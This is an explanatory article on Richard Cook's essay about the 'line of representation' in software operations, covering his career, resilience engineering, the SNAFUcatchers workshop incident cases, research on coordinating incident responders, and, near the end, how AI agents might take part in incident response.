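# Richard Cook's "Above the Line, Below the Line" and the work of Adaptive Capacity Labs

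## Richard Cook and the founding of Adaptive Capacity Labs

Richard I. Cook (1953–2022) was a physician and safety researcher who studied how people keep complicated and hazardous systems working. Late in his career he turned to software. In *Above the Line, Below the Line*, Cook (2019) argued that engineers never see or touch the software they run, only representations of it, and that it keeps running because people keep revising their incomplete ideas of how it works. The short essay draws on some thirty years of research, most of it outside computing. It also sets out the thinking behind Adaptive Capacity Labs, the consultancy Cook started in 2017 with John Allspaw, previously chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, and David Woods, an engineering professor at Ohio State University. The firm studies incidents, in which a company's software malfunctions and its staff work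 to fix it.

### From software to anesthesia

After graduating from Lawrence University in Wisconsin in 1975, Cook became a software engineer at Control Data Corporation, where he did engineering calculations with punch cards. In 1980 he decided to go to medical school. In Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Career, Accomplishments, and Impact of Richard I. Cook*, Woods, Allspaw and their colleague Michael O'Connor recall that he did so partly because computers showed promise for supporting clinical work some day.

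Cook received his medical degree in 1986 and joined Ohio State's anesthesiology department as a researcher the next year. He studied what physicians do, and how they deal with computers, when something goes wrong during an operation. In 1988 he began working with Woods, whose group had just moved to the university's department of industrial and systems engineering. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation funded their research on what expertise in anesthesia consists of and how it protects patients. Through Woods's laboratory, Cook also worked on aviation, air traffic control, space operations and semiconductor manufacturing. In 1994 he finished his residency and moved to the University of Chicago, where he treated patients and later founded his own laboratory.

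### "How Complex Systems Fail"

Cook's best-known paper, from 1998, is four pages long and has eighteen numbered points. He first fit it onto two pages of card stock so that people could keep it at hand. Three of its ideas reappear in the essay on software.

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook argued that accidents have several causes. Hospitals, power stations and transport networks have defenses against their hazards, such as backup equipment, training and procedures, which stop most faults before they do harm. According to Cook, a catastrophe therefore requires several small failures to combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. He concluded that naming a single "root cause" after an accident is a mistake, and that people do it out of a social need to blame something specific.

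The argument does not quite support the conclusion. If every contributing failure was necessary, then removing any one of them would have prevented that accident, and a reviewer might sensibly pick the one that is cheapest to fix or most likely to recur. Cook answered that the same accident is very unlikely to happen twice, because the mix of faults keeps changing, and that remedies tend to complicate a system and so add new faults. He gave no figures for either claim.

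The paper next argues that a complex system always contains a mix of flaws that have not yet caused trouble, which safety researchers call latent failures. Removing all of them would cost too much, and it is hard to tell before an accident which ones matter. So the system always runs partly broken, even when nothing seems wrong.

In Cook's account, the people who work in a partly broken system keep it going. They notice when conditions are drifting and adjust, usually by choosing a routine they know well and occasionally by inventing something new. Cook wrote that these adjustments "actually create safety from moment to moment". On this view, people create safety continuously, and an organization cannot buy it or install it once and for all.

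The paper is a list of assertions with almost no evidence. The evidence is in Cook's longer work. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook describe a 1947 study by Fitts and Jones of military aircraft accidents that investigators had attributed to pilot error. Fitts and Jones found that pilots misread instruments or used the wrong control fairly often, particularly when they were busy, because of the cockpit's layout. Pilots often caught these slips in time, and disasters and near misses usually happened only when a slip coincided with something else. The study illustrates all three of Cook's ideas: the flaw was present on every flight, pilots usually compensated for it, and a crash usually required a combination of factors. But the study covered only cockpits, and when Cook wrote his paper it was still an open question whether software companies work the same way.

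### Two episodes with automation

In another of the eighteen points, Cook warns that new technology introduced to eliminate familiar small failures tends to make rarer, larger ones possible. He had seen something similar himself. In 1992, while he and his partners were studying new equipment in the operating room, someone called to say that "something interesting" was going on. They found a computerized infusion device, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, delivering a clinically significant medication while apparently switched off. The anesthesia team had acted quickly, and the drug was running into a garbage can.

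Over the next 48 hours Cook built an apparatus to show what the device was doing inside, partly using skills from amateur radio. His colleagues report that he found many design problems this way. Their account is a friendly one, written for a memorial, but it fits the later essay closely because the clinicians could know the machine's state only from its display and controls, which misled them.

Nineteen years later Cook wrote a public dissent on the same subject. He was a member of a committee on the safety of health IT, meaning electronic patient records, computerized ordering of drugs and tests, and similar software. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, had set up the committee. Its report came out in November 2011, with Cook's dissent as Appendix E.

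Cook's *Dissenting Statement* (2012) made one recommendation, that the Secretary of Health and Human Services direct the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate health IT as Class III medical devices. This would include all electronic health records, their components, and the exchanges that pass records between institutions. US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Tongue depressors are in Class I and hearing aids are in Class II. Class III is for devices, such as external defibrillators, that sustain life, are of substantial importance in preventing impairment of health, or present a potentially unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

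Cook gave three reasons for regulating health IT as a Class III medical device. First, vendors promoted it as essential to safe care, which is close to the legal test for Class III. Second, the software affected nearly everything that happens in a hospital or doctor's office, and would soon affect every patient in the country. Third, it had already killed or maimed at least a few people. Nobody knew how many, because nobody had looked systematically. Unlike makers of medical devices, health IT vendors did not have to report injuries connected with their products, and some had contracts that stopped customers from discussing problems openly.

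Cook's dissent describes one patient's case. An ultrasound report in an electronic record appeared to show a failed pregnancy, and a few days later the patient had a procedure to clear the uterus. Four weeks after that she came back with abdominal pain, and a second scan showed a pregnancy of 21 weeks. The first scan was several weeks older than the record it appeared in, because the report had been copied forward. A damaged fetus was delivered at 26 weeks. The software had not crashed, and Cook thought most harm from health IT must be of this less visible kind, in which correct data appear in the wrong context and a clinician misreads them. One case cannot establish how common such harm is, and part of Cook's point was that nobody would find out without compulsory reporting.

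The rest of the committee saw more to lose from strict regulation. In the same report, the Institute of Medicine's *A Shared Responsibility for Improving Health IT Safety* (2012), the committee wrote that health IT had significantly improved care and reduced errors in some areas, and that staying with paper records could itself put patients at risk. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the committee's chair, Warden, objected that the dissent did not mention how Class III regulation could affect innovation. That is a fair criticism, since Cook's text does not discuss it. The two sides disagreed less about classification than their tone suggests. The majority wanted the FDA, if it had to regulate, to consider a more flexible scheme outside the usual classes. Cook allowed that health IT perhaps needed its own class, but argued for Class III under the existing rules.

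The federal government took the opposite course from the one Cook recommended. A later federal report, covered in Healthcare IT News' *A 'false sense of security'*, concluded that health records, order entry and similar products posed "sufficiently low risk" to need no clearance before sale. Congress then excluded some kinds of medical software from the legal definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act. AMIA (2018), the professional association for medical informatics, reviewed research on the excluded functions for the FDA. It found that some health IT had unambiguously saved lives and that design, installation, training and maintenance can all affect safety. These findings give some support to Cook's diagnosis but rather less to his remedy.

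Cook had designed technology for clinicians himself and did not oppose computers in medicine. He complained that designers often built automation for an imagined version of the work, so it added tasks when people were busiest.

### Resilience engineering and adaptive capacity

By the time of the dissent, Cook belonged to a field called resilience engineering. Woods had proposed it between 2000 and 2003 in response to a run of accidents at the US space agency NASA. Woods (2022), in *Resilience is a Verb*, lists three failed space exploration missions in 1999 and the period leading up to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. In his view, NASA's systems had grown brittle under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper". In 2004 Cook joined a meeting in Sweden where researchers discussed a proposal by Woods and Erik Hollnagel to design resilience into systems. The field's first book followed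 in 2006, and Cook co-wrote three of its chapters.

Resilience engineering is concerned with how people keep complex systems working while things constantly go wrong. In *On adaptive capacity in incident response* (2021), Cook, Allspaw and the engineer Beth Adele Long distinguish it from the study of resilience. Those who study resilience want to know what it is and how it works, while resilience engineers try to strengthen the resilience a system already has.

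In the same article, adaptive capacity is the ability of a person or organization to adapt when circumstances change. Unlike a backup generator, which a hospital installs because it expects the power to fail one day, adaptive capacity is for trouble that nobody expected. It consists of things like experienced people with time to spare, or a way of retreating that someone kept open. Cook's short definition of resilience was "being poised to adapt", which Allspaw quoted in a talk that InfoQ (2019) reported. The talk also touched on the problem that organizations have to prepare for surprises without being able to justify the preparation economically. An expert with time to spare looks much like waste until the surprise arrives.

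### The SNAFUcatchers consortium

Allspaw provided the link to software. He became known in 2009 for a conference talk on how developers and operations staff could cooperate to release new code more than ten times a day. He also helped organize Velocity, a conference for people who run large websites, where Cook spoke in 2012 on how complex systems fail. Allspaw came to think that resilience engineering could substantially improve how software companies work.

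Cook was professor of healthcare systems safety at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm from 2012 to 2015. Around 2015, Woods was working with Allspaw and others in the industry to plan a partnership between Ohio State and software companies, and he invited Cook back to the university to help start it. They called it SNAFUcatchers, after the old military slang for a muddle. Allspaw called himself "an instigator" of the group in *My Next Step*, on Kitchen Soap.

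Its first project ended with a workshop in New York on 14 and 15 March 2017. About 20 people came from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange operator IEX and Ohio State, and a few more joined by video. A severe winter storm named Stella shut down the city during the workshop. Out-of-town participants could not get home, so the discussion continued informally for a third day. The workshop and its report were both named after the storm.

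The Ohio State researchers had by then spent weeks inside the companies, watching engineers at work. For the workshop, they asked each company's team to present one anomaly, a case in which the system did something its engineers did not expect. Teams could choose any anomaly for which they had already held a post-incident review. On the first day, each team explained what had happened and how it had responded, while engineers from the other companies questioned them. On the second day, the whole group looked for common themes. SNAFUcatchers explained that it used this format because experts are usually much better at solving problems than at describing how they solve them, so a researcher learns more by taking them through a real case than by asking about their methods.

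The companies selected the workshop's three cases. The organizers describe all three as trouble that engineers contained before it became an outage, although in one of them a service that hundreds of the company's own teams used every day had stopped responding. Studying such cases is a reasonable way to learn how skilled people succeed, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, and the workshop had no badly handled cases for comparison.

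The report still reached about 20,000 readers, according to Cook's colleagues. It contained the first version of the essay's main idea, a diagram in which a green line represented the screens, keyboards and other interfaces between the people above it and the technology below.

### The firm and the essay

Allspaw left Etsy in May 2017. He described it simply as leaving his role, but Technical.ly's *Former Etsy CTO John Allspaw is launching a new company* (2017) reported that Etsy had fired him in a shake-up in which the chief executive and 140 other employees also lost their jobs. After a summer off, he announced Adaptive Capacity Labs, with Cook and Woods as his partners. Technical.ly wrote that the business would save companies money by preventing incidents. Allspaw's announcement did not promise prevention. He wanted to help companies do more than fill in a template when they review incidents,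 and use the reviews to learn how their people and systems really work. This is closer to Cook's view, in his 1998 paper, that faults are always present and no organization can get rid of them all.

Research continued alongside the consulting. Laura Maguire, for example, worked as a researcher with the consortium from 2017 to 2020, according to her speaker biography at USENIX, an association for computing professionals.

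Cook's essay appeared in *ACM Queue*, a magazine for working software engineers, in the last issue of 2019 (volume 17, number 6). It was the first of four articles there on the human side of running software. The magazine's publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, reprinted it for a wider readership in the March 2020 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, which is probably why some lists of Cook's work date it to 2020.

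Cook died at home on 31 August 2022. AI agents that write and repair software came into wide use only after that, so any application of the essay to them is other people's work.

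## How engineers understand software they cannot see

Cook built his essay around a diagram that first appeared in SNAFUcatchers' 2017 workshop report, *Winter storm STELLA*. The researchers arrived at it through four drawings, each including more in "the system" than the one before.

The first drawing shows only the product, which consists of the company's own code plus the databases, network equipment and other parts it gets from outside. Many engineers mean only this when they talk about "the system". The next drawing adds the tools engineers use on the product, such as programs that test new code, release it to customers and monitor how it runs.

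The people come next, each with a thought bubble containing a small sketch of the technology. The sketches, which are similar but never identical, represent mental models. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to interpret what they see and predict what an action will do.

The final drawing adds the green line of screens, keyboards and other interfaces, which the workshop report calls the line of representation. The line separates the people, organizations and processes above it, which build, direct and repair the technology, from the code, tools, services and computing capacity below it. Customers, like engineers, reach the product only through a screen.

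The models differ partly because people look at different screens. In *Working at the Center of the Cyclone* (2018), Cook told software managers and engineers that no model is "privileged" as the real system. People can only compare their models and test them. Allspaw did not want to make the models all the same because, as he said in IT Revolution's recorded talk *How Your Systems Keep Running Day After Day* (2017), if everybody had the same model, everybody would have the same blind spots.

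### Knowledge by inference

An engineer who wants to know whether a server is healthy types a command and reads the text that appears. She doesn't see the server itself, and she can interpret the text only because she has an idea of what produced it. If that idea is wrong, she may misread accurate text. A wrong idea can also lead her to take the wrong action, because she has to predict what a command will do before she types it. Cook's central inference is that people gain all their knowledge of the technology below the line this way, by using mental models to interpret representations, so their knowledge is only as good as those models.

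Cook and Allspaw sometimes put this too strongly. In an illustrated version of his talk on the Adaptive Capacity Labs website, Allspaw calls the screens a "keyhole" and points out that nobody ever sees code run. But he also says that what is below the line "doesn't exist", then says a few sentences later that it is real. Cook told his audience that everything that happens in a system happens above the line. This can't be literally true, because a server can run out of memory at night with nobody watching. The workshop report has a more careful version, in which the technology is real but people cannot perceive or manipulate it directly, and this is enough to support the argument.

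### The Logstash case

Such an inference failed in one of the three cases at the workshop. A company was starting a group of servers that normally ran reliably, but the startup was exceptionally slow. Even listing the files in a folder took minutes on the main server.

The engineers examined the main server and the others and found nothing unusual. The internal network also seemed to be working. They rearranged the network so that they could start the system from a backup server, which appeared to solve the problem until the backup slowed down too. They then began to prepare for a major outage.

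The trouble came from Logstash, a program that collects the records software keeps of its own activity. Logstash was behaving erratically and could process messages from the main server only occasionally. Unsent messages filled the memory where the server holds network data, and the server's own logging began to stall. This did more harm than it normally would have because the company had also installed snoopy, a program that intercepted every command engineers typed and tried to write it to the log. Each command hung until that attempt timed out. When the engineers shut Logstash down, the startup finished.

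The screen correctly showed that commands were taking minutes to run. But the engineers' mental model of the system did not include the possibility that listing files could depend on snoopy, a logging program further down the chain, and they did not consider that possibility until late in the response. The company had installed snoopy partly to provide timelines for post-incident reviews.

SNAFUcatchers also noticed that engineers at all the companies fell back on typed commands when something broke. The engineers treated dashboards and automated tools as indirect, and typed commands as closer to contact with the machine. The Logstash case is a good argument against that view, because the fault affected the typed commands themselves. They belong to the line of representation as much as any dashboard does.

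### Is software a special case?

In his essay, Cook concedes much of the objection that programmers can read the source code. He wrote that people who repair software can also query running programs and see statistics almost as events happen, and he thought no other field offered so much detail. But he added that the volume of detail makes it hard to find the relevant chain of cause and effect. When people told him that they did know what was below the line, he answered that "it's all inference", even when they run tests and watch the representations change.

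A fuel gauge only measures what is in the tank, but the computer's instructions come from the source code itself, so a careful reader can often work out exactly what a small program will do. This is still inference, but that doesn't make it unreliable. Reading code helps much less when the problem comes from how programs interact. An engineer could have read all the source code of Logstash and snoopy without learning that the company had connected them in a way that could freeze a terminal.

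The essay does not address the more philosophical objection that all knowledge from instruments is indirect. Adrian Colyer comes close to raising it in a 2020 commentary on the workshop report *STELLA*, where he compares the argument to the point that people experience objects only through their senses. He meant the comparison as an explanation, but it also suggests a criticism, because if people know everything indirectly, the line of representation marks nothing peculiar to software.

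Software probably differs from other fields in degree, because people in other fields usually have a second way to check what their equipment is doing. In 1992, the infusion device that Cook investigated appeared to be off, but the anesthesia team could see the drug running into a garbage can. An engineer who listens to a server's fans will learn almost nothing about what the code is doing. Engineers mostly have to check one screen by looking at another, and this matters most when several screens depend on the same broken part.

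### Why no model is complete

Woods thought that even a diligent engineer could not build a complete and accurate model of a complex system. The workshop report opens with "Woods' theorem": as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one agent's model of it falls rapidly. An agent can be a person or, as Colyer notes, a piece of software.

In spite of the name, the report contains no proof of the theorem. Nor does it define complexity or accuracy, or measure either. Cook repeated the sentence in his talk and his essay without filling these gaps. There are, however, several arguments for something like it:

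- Woods reasons from limited resources. People develop and run every system with finite means in a changing environment, so no plan, procedure or automated tool can cover everything that will come up.
- According to *The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge*, an entry on cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), a model has to be simpler than whatever it represents. Otherwise working through the model would take as long as waiting for the real event, and nobody could anticipate anything.
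- Colyer counts combinations. The number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and if each component can be either working or broken, every new one doubles the number of possible states. Ten components have 45 pairs and 1,024 states. Twenty have 190 pairs and more than a million states. Components that designers meant to keep apart can still interact, because they may share storage or a network.

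These are good reasons to think that every model leaves something out, but weaker reasons to think that models rapidly become less accurate, because the omissions may not matter. Drivers can find their way with a road map that omits nearly everything about a city. Programmers also divide software into parts so that someone working on one part can ignore most of the others. A proper test would compare how well engineers predict the behavior of systems of different sizes, but neither the report nor the essay contains one.

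Cook's own version of the point is easier to defend. He argues in the essay that an engineer's model of a system can't be both complete and current. Learning a large system takes time, and other people keep changing it meanwhile. By the time an engineer has studied all of it, the parts she learned first will have changed. If she keeps up with the latest changes instead, she will have time for only some of the parts. SNAFUcatchers mention a website that its engineers changed as often as twenty times a day. In an extract in Adaptive Capacity Labs' *Chapter in "Seeking SRE"* (2018), Cook and Allspaw call the modern system a "constantly changing melange of hardware and software".

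The dilemma requires only that a system change faster than one person can learn it. This is very plausible for a large internet company but false for a small program that nobody has touched in years. Cook tended to blur the distinction between complexity and change, and in his 2018 talk he exaggerated by saying they are the same thing. An old payroll program that never changes can still be bewildering, and a clock is easy to understand even though it changes every second.

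### Strange loops

Engineers' incomplete mental models are most dangerous when they omit a dependency. All three workshop cases involved what SNAFUcatchers call a strange loop, in which part of a system depends on a function it also provides. In the Logstash case, the engineers needed logs to diagnose a logging failure. Each command they typed to investigate sent another message toward the blocked log and slowed the system further.

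The Apache case began with a single test server. Its setup failed because the available version of Apache, a program that serves web pages, was incompatible with a new application. The engineers changed the setup instructions to install the newest version, believing that work on one server could not affect the rest. But an automatic updater, which ran every ten minutes, picked up the new instructions and began applying them to several hundred servers, where the new Apache failed to start. The engineers recognized the problem quickly, but their monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so they lost some of their view of the system. The cleanup took several hours. During that time, the site relied on a handful of servers that had kept the old version because their updaters were broken.

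In the Travis CI case, the service that one company's teams used to build and test software stopped responding because a message queue, which passes jobs between programs, was failing. The engineers deleted stalled machines and restarted the service, but the trouble came back. They then learned that the outside supplier hosting the queue had had a capacity problem in the same data center. The supplier's control panel showed the queue as healthy, and the supplier assured them it was. The engineers moved to a new queue anyway, which worked. They would normally have made the change through Travis CI itself, which was down, but somebody had set up a fallback method in advance.

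This last case is perhaps the clearest example of a false representation. The engineers got past it by trusting their own inference over the control panel, which counts against reading Cook as saying that people depend entirely on what their screens show.

People at the workshop often described their surprise as "I didn't know that it worked this way". SNAFUcatchers distinguish situational surprises, which fit what someone already believed about the system, from fundamental surprises, which refute a basic belief and force the person to revise their model. One early reader of the report described the even more unsettling experience of an engineer who repairs something and then cannot imagine how it had ever worked before. The report states that surprises in information technology are often fundamental, but gives no count.

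### Dark debt

Programmers have long used "technical debt" to mean shortcuts that let them release software sooner but create extra work later. They know when they take a shortcut, can see it in the code, and can remove it by rewriting. A workshop participant proposed the name "dark debt", by analogy with dark matter, for a weakness that nobody can see until it causes an anomaly. It lies mainly in the interactions between parts, so examining each part separately does not reveal it. In the workshop cases, the weaknesses had been present for weeks or months before a minor event triggered them.

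If dark debt is common, undoing the latest change, the usual first remedy for a failure, should often not work. Cook said in 2018 that fewer than half of the incidents his group saw were related to the latest release, but he did not say how many incidents they saw.

A more recent outage, at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025, has a similar history. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, a blog post about the outage, quotes Google's explanation that the faulty code had gone out region by region without ever running. A policy change triggered it two weeks after its release on 29 May. Google had released the code gradually to limit the damage from any fault, but this put the same dormant fault in every region.

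SNAFUcatchers expected critics to say that good design, code review and thorough testing can prevent dark debt. They replied that companies had already used these methods on the systems that failed, and listed ten well-known outages, including those at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and Delta Air Lines in 2016. These outages show that the methods do not catch everything, which few critics would deny. The report describes dark debt as unrecognizable in advance, but its cases show only that nobody had recognized it. A trial run of the Apache instructions on a copy of the live system might well have exposed the problem, and so might a test of Google's code that included the policy change.

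### What the three cases can show

The three well-handled cases are a poor guide to how often engineers succeed or how often their models are wrong. Every case was an anomaly, so each was bound to reveal a mistaken or missing belief, and nobody counted the days on which the models worked. The workshop could not test Woods' theorem because it had no simple systems to compare with the complex ones. Three cases are also far too few to support the report's remark that strange loops are common in modern computing.

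Outsiders cannot check the details either. Allspaw said in IT Revolution's recording that the researchers examined one incident each at IBM, Etsy and IEX. The report does not identify which case came from which company, because the participants had met under a promise of anonymity.

The cases show that skilled engineers can misunderstand their own systems in the way Cook describes, and they include enough detail about how it happened for other engineers to judge. After every presentation, people from the other companies said they could see how it had happened, or that it had happened to them, which is modest evidence that the cases were not isolated.

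### One system or two

Cook concludes in the essay that the people above the diagram's line and the technology below it form one system, not two, because people keep changing the technology and their experience with it keeps changing them. He compares this with the 1970s, when researchers on human-computer interaction stopped treating the operator and the computer as independent.

The Apache case supports him. The failure resulted from an automatic updater, a default setting and an engineer's belief that the change was safe. A purely technical account would omit that belief, while an account of only the engineer's mistake wouldn't explain why it spread to hundreds of machines.

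Cook also argued that the same kinds of faults occur on both sides of the line. Large software systems run on many machines at once and fail in characteristic ways. A network can split into halves that no longer communicate, a component can receive more work than it can handle, or one failure can set off others. The essay predicts that groups of people will fail in similar ways. Two teams might lose touch and act on different information, for instance, or a manager might get more messages than she can answer. Such parallels are a little too easy to imagine, since almost any two networks resemble each other when described this generally, and Cook doesn't say what would count against the idea.

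In his talk the year before, Cook had called it a hypothesis. He derived it from Conant and Ashby's principle in control theory that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Cook took this to mean that whatever controls a system must be as complex as the system. Even if that is right, two equally complex things can break in different ways.

Cook claims that an organization and its technology shape each other. Conway's law, an older and narrower idea, covers only the organization's effect on the technology. Conway argued in 1968 that when an organization designs a system, the design copies the way its people communicate. If two departments rarely talk, for example, their programs will probably be poorly connected.

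There is some evidence for both directions. SNAFUcatchers saw companies' chat channels and automated assistants multiply in patterns that reproduced the structure of the organization, and cited Conway to explain it. Allspaw's talk gives an example of the opposite direction. After the "flash crash" of 2010 and several later failures in financial trading, the US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote detailed rules for trading software, and Allspaw argued that such rules then affect companies' staffing and budgets. This is a case of technology changing organizations, as Cook says it does, but a trading firm can hire more compliance staff without its departments coming to resemble its software or failing in the same ways.

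## How people keep the system running, and what AI agents change

Cook's essay in ACM Queue opens by asking how long a company's website would last if everyone who looks after it suddenly stopped working. Engineers at many companies have to step in several times a week, and at some companies several times a day. Companies usually describe these episodes in public as minor, like a cold, but Cook thought that from the inside they looked more like intensive care, with experts on duty around the clock.

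### Five reasons people can keep up

No engineer can learn a large system as fast as it changes, so it is a little surprising that engineers manage to repair one at all. Cook thought they could only just keep pace, and gave five reasons:

- The people who repair the software often built it, so they know what it depends on and what its designers assumed. Those who didn't build it often know who did. Cook thought this set them apart from pilots and nurses.
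- They can inspect the inside of the software in more detail than people in other fields can inspect their equipment.
- Failures keep showing them where their understanding is wrong. Beth Long calls these places "the explody bits". They move as the software changes, which is why Cook saw little use in long-run collections of past incidents.
- They belong to what the learning researchers Lave and Wenger call a community of practice. Newcomers learn by taking small parts in real work, veterans go back over old ground with them, and people who change employers take their knowledge along.
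- The work has stayed demanding. Breakdowns come so often, and need such different remedies, that the community has to keep recruiting and relearning.

The last item explains why engineers have to keep up, but not how they can. Cook may have meant that they maintain their skills through constant practice, though he doesn't say so. The other items are also in some tension with each other. If engineers change employers often, many of them must be repairing software that other people built, and the essay gives no figures on how often engineers repair software they built themselves.

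### Why responders need each other

Even with these advantages, one engineer's mental model covers only part of the system. Cook expected most incidents to need several people, who combine, test and revise their models as they go. Lorin Hochstein, a reliability engineer and former software researcher who wrote the blog post *How incidents can teach us about what's already working well*, gives an example. When a database gets more requests than it can handle, the people who run it can see that the requests have changed, but to learn why, they have to ask the team whose program sends them.

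According to Cook, this is easy when one team looks after the broken part. It is much harder when the symptoms appear far from their source, because nobody knows whose knowledge would help. Two other articles in the same issue of the magazine are about how responders cope.

### How responders form and drop hypotheses

*Approaching Overload* (Grayson, 2019), a conference paper on the research behind Grayson's magazine article, analyzes four incidents that members of the SNAFUcatchers consortium donated. Grayson picked them from a larger set because they involved overload and were hard to diagnose. She worked mainly from the chat messages the engineers sent each other during the incidents. She marked where somebody proposed an explanation, revised an idea of how the system worked, or changed something. She charted the explanations over time, next to the signals that prompted them, and separated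 tentative ideas from those that people acted on.

Woods and Allspaw summarize the results in their introduction to that issue of ACM Queue. Responders typically considered several hypotheses at once, and the set kept changing. Sometimes new evidence overturned an explanation they thought was confirmed. Woods and Allspaw conclude that a good response depends on considering a wide range of hypotheses and being ready to revise them. This is plausible, but four incidents are too few to show that teams with more hypotheses do better.

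Grayson also compared how people and automation dealt with overload. The four broad options are to drop some of the work, do it less thoroughly, bring in more resources, or move the work to a quieter time. Automation relied mostly on the first two or three, while people used all four and did more of the longer-range planning.

Because she chose incidents that involved overload, finding it in all four doesn't show how common it is. The chat also recorded only what people typed, and she had no computer logs to compare it with. She suggested that a person or tool could follow the hypotheses in the chat and prompt the group to consider others. Such a tool was a rather speculative idea in 2019, but the job now seems well suited to a language model.

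### The costs of coordination

Laura Maguire's article in ACM Queue starts with an outage at a service with more than 77,000 users. At 9:22 a user asked in a chat channel whether others were seeing errors, and within minutes 40 people had replied that they were. By 9:23 five responders were checking logs and dashboards. In less than seven minutes they had proposed eight hypotheses and discarded five. Within ten minutes ten people were responding, and they had contacted the support teams of three other services.

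Maguire examines the effort it takes to work together at this speed. To bring in another expert, somebody has to notice that the group lacks a skill, work out who has it and is free, reach that person, wait for an answer, arrange access to the right tools and prepare a summary. This is a small burden on an ordinary day, but during an outage it falls on people who are already overloaded.

Bringing the expert up to date also takes time. Newcomers either ask for a briefing, which interrupts the people who could give one, or search a long list of messages for the few that matter. Some responders move to a private chat where they can think, and everyone else loses track of their progress. Maguire found that reviewers often treat these side channels as a breach of procedure and try to prevent them. She would rather allow them and help the subgroups report back.

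Maguire also criticizes the role of incident commander, which software companies borrowed from disaster response. The commander directs the other responders and makes the urgent decisions. Directing them well requires following the technical details, which leaves less time for directing. One person can do both in a slow or familiar incident, but Maguire argues that in a fast one the commander becomes a bottleneck and decisions fall behind events. In the slides for her talk *How Many Is Too Much?*, she recommends that incident command be "A role, not THE role". Responders would recruit others, share information and pick up the commander's neglected tasks as the situation requires, which she calls adaptive choreography.

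The research behind this is larger than Grayson's. For her dissertation, *The Secret Lives of SREs* (2020), Maguire examined 62 incidents at four organizations over three years. The magazine article appeared before she finished and doesn't give the number of incidents it draws on. Besides reading transcripts, she spent two summers alongside response teams at IBM, watching them work and interviewing them (*Controlling the cognitive costs of coordination during incident response*). She saw chat channels with several hundred onlookers, who could anticipate when somebody would need them. But they were also a distraction, and the core team sometimes moved to a private channel.

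This is good evidence that the costs of coordination exist and that engineers work around them. It is weaker evidence against incident commanders, because the article doesn't compare incidents with and without one. A fair comparison would be hard to make, since companies presumably appoint commanders for their worst incidents. Somebody also still has to keep the group informed, which is why Hochstein values an incident manager. Maguire's proposal would spread that work among more people without removing it.

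### A company that shared its experts

Cook and Long studied one company's attempt to get experts to an incident quickly in *Building and revising adaptive capacity sharing for technical incident response* (*Applied Ergonomics*, 2021). The abstract does not name the company, which belonged to the consortium. Each of the company's development teams had its own engineer on call for the parts that team looked after. The company then had a series of overlapping incidents that were hard to diagnose, and the engineers handling them began to burn out.

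Some experienced engineers set up a support group, which began with eight engineers and engineering managers from various teams. One member was on call each week, and anyone in the company could bring that person in if an incident was severe or dragged on. The group met weekly to review recent incidents and adjust its methods.

Each member was on call one week in eight and planned lighter, interruptible work for that week. The home team's workload stayed the same. A team of five with one member in the group therefore lost at most a fifth of its labor in the on-call week, or 2.5 percent averaged over the eight weeks. The real burden probably didn't match these figures exactly, because on-call members were supposed to join incidents only occasionally but usually followed all of them so that they could step in faster.

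The group soon found that responders put off calling for help, or didn't call at all. Some were too absorbed in the problem to think of it, and others were sure they could manage alone. So one member wrote a program that tracked open incidents and automatically paged the on-call expert when an incident reached a certain length or severity. This removed one of the burdens Maguire describes, deciding to ask for help.

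Over time members dropped out, and those who remained were on call more often. The company had given the group no formal support in its early days, but it then began recruiting and training new members and set up an apprenticeship. It offered financial incentives and counted the work toward promotion. Members no longer had to take their home team's on-call shifts as well, and term limits spread the work among more people.

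Cook, Allspaw and Long report three benefits in a summary for software engineers: responders resolved some incidents faster, they worried less because they knew an expert would come, and fewer senior engineers dropped their own work whenever an alarm went off. The summary includes no measurements of these benefits, such as repair times from before and after or a survey of the responders. Since the company started the group after an unusually bad run of incidents, things might have improved somewhat without it. The only outcome with much support is that volunteers kept leaving until the company made the job worth doing.

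According to the case study's abstract, the case turned out as Woods' theory predicted, and one mark of a resilient system is that its units can draw on each other's adaptive capacity. A single company can illustrate this general claim but isn't enough to establish it. Cook and Long also limited their claim to settings where incidents are neither too rare nor too frequent, last minutes to hours, and include both minor and major ones.

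### AI agents as responders

In 2019 Cook wrote that enthusiasts had predicted that people's role would shrink, but that there was "no sign of this happening". Woods and Allspaw called people the "unique source" of the adaptive capacity that incident response needs.

Cook's statement is out of date for writing software. AI agents now write a great deal of code that people would have written in 2019, and by early 2026 Hochstein considered the value of AI coding tools firmly established. But Cook was writing mainly about keeping systems running, which has changed more slowly. PagerDuty, Datadog, Microsoft and several startups sell agents that investigate incidents. Hochstein had the impression that companies were still evaluating these agents but already adopting the coding tools.

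In June 2026 Hochstein published an appeal to academics, *Dear researchers* (2026), in which he called AI incident tools "hit-and-miss". Sometimes they find the problem and sometimes they are far off, and it is hard to tell from the output how much to trust it. The tools therefore add another signal for responders who already have too many to reconcile. This is one engineer's judgment, and he says it is unclear how effective the tools are. AI models have also improved considerably since June.

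One possible reason for the gap is that ending an incident is a different job from writing good code. Hochstein describes an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. A new internal service was requesting fifteen to twenty thousand items in one message, and the program that answered opened a separate network connection for each. The program ran out of ports, the numbered slots that connections use, then ran short of memory and kept crashing. The engineers changed it to spread its connections over many local addresses, each with its own supply of ports. This ended the outage before they had found the underlying cause, and they later removed the change. One of them, Jim Calabro, said it was "insane but did the job". Responders have to be willing to make changes like this, but we can't tell from this case whether an agent would have thought of it.

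Hochstein's more interesting objection is that every incident product he knew of was meant to diagnose and repair, and none to coordinate a group of responders. He expects any single agent to sometimes become fixated on a wrong explanation, as people do, so that difficult incidents will always need several agents, several people or a mixture. Somebody then has to keep them all up to date. An agent can summarize an incident for a newcomer who asks, but the summary soon becomes outdated. To do better, the agent would have to notice what information each of the other responders was missing, which would require a model of their mental models.

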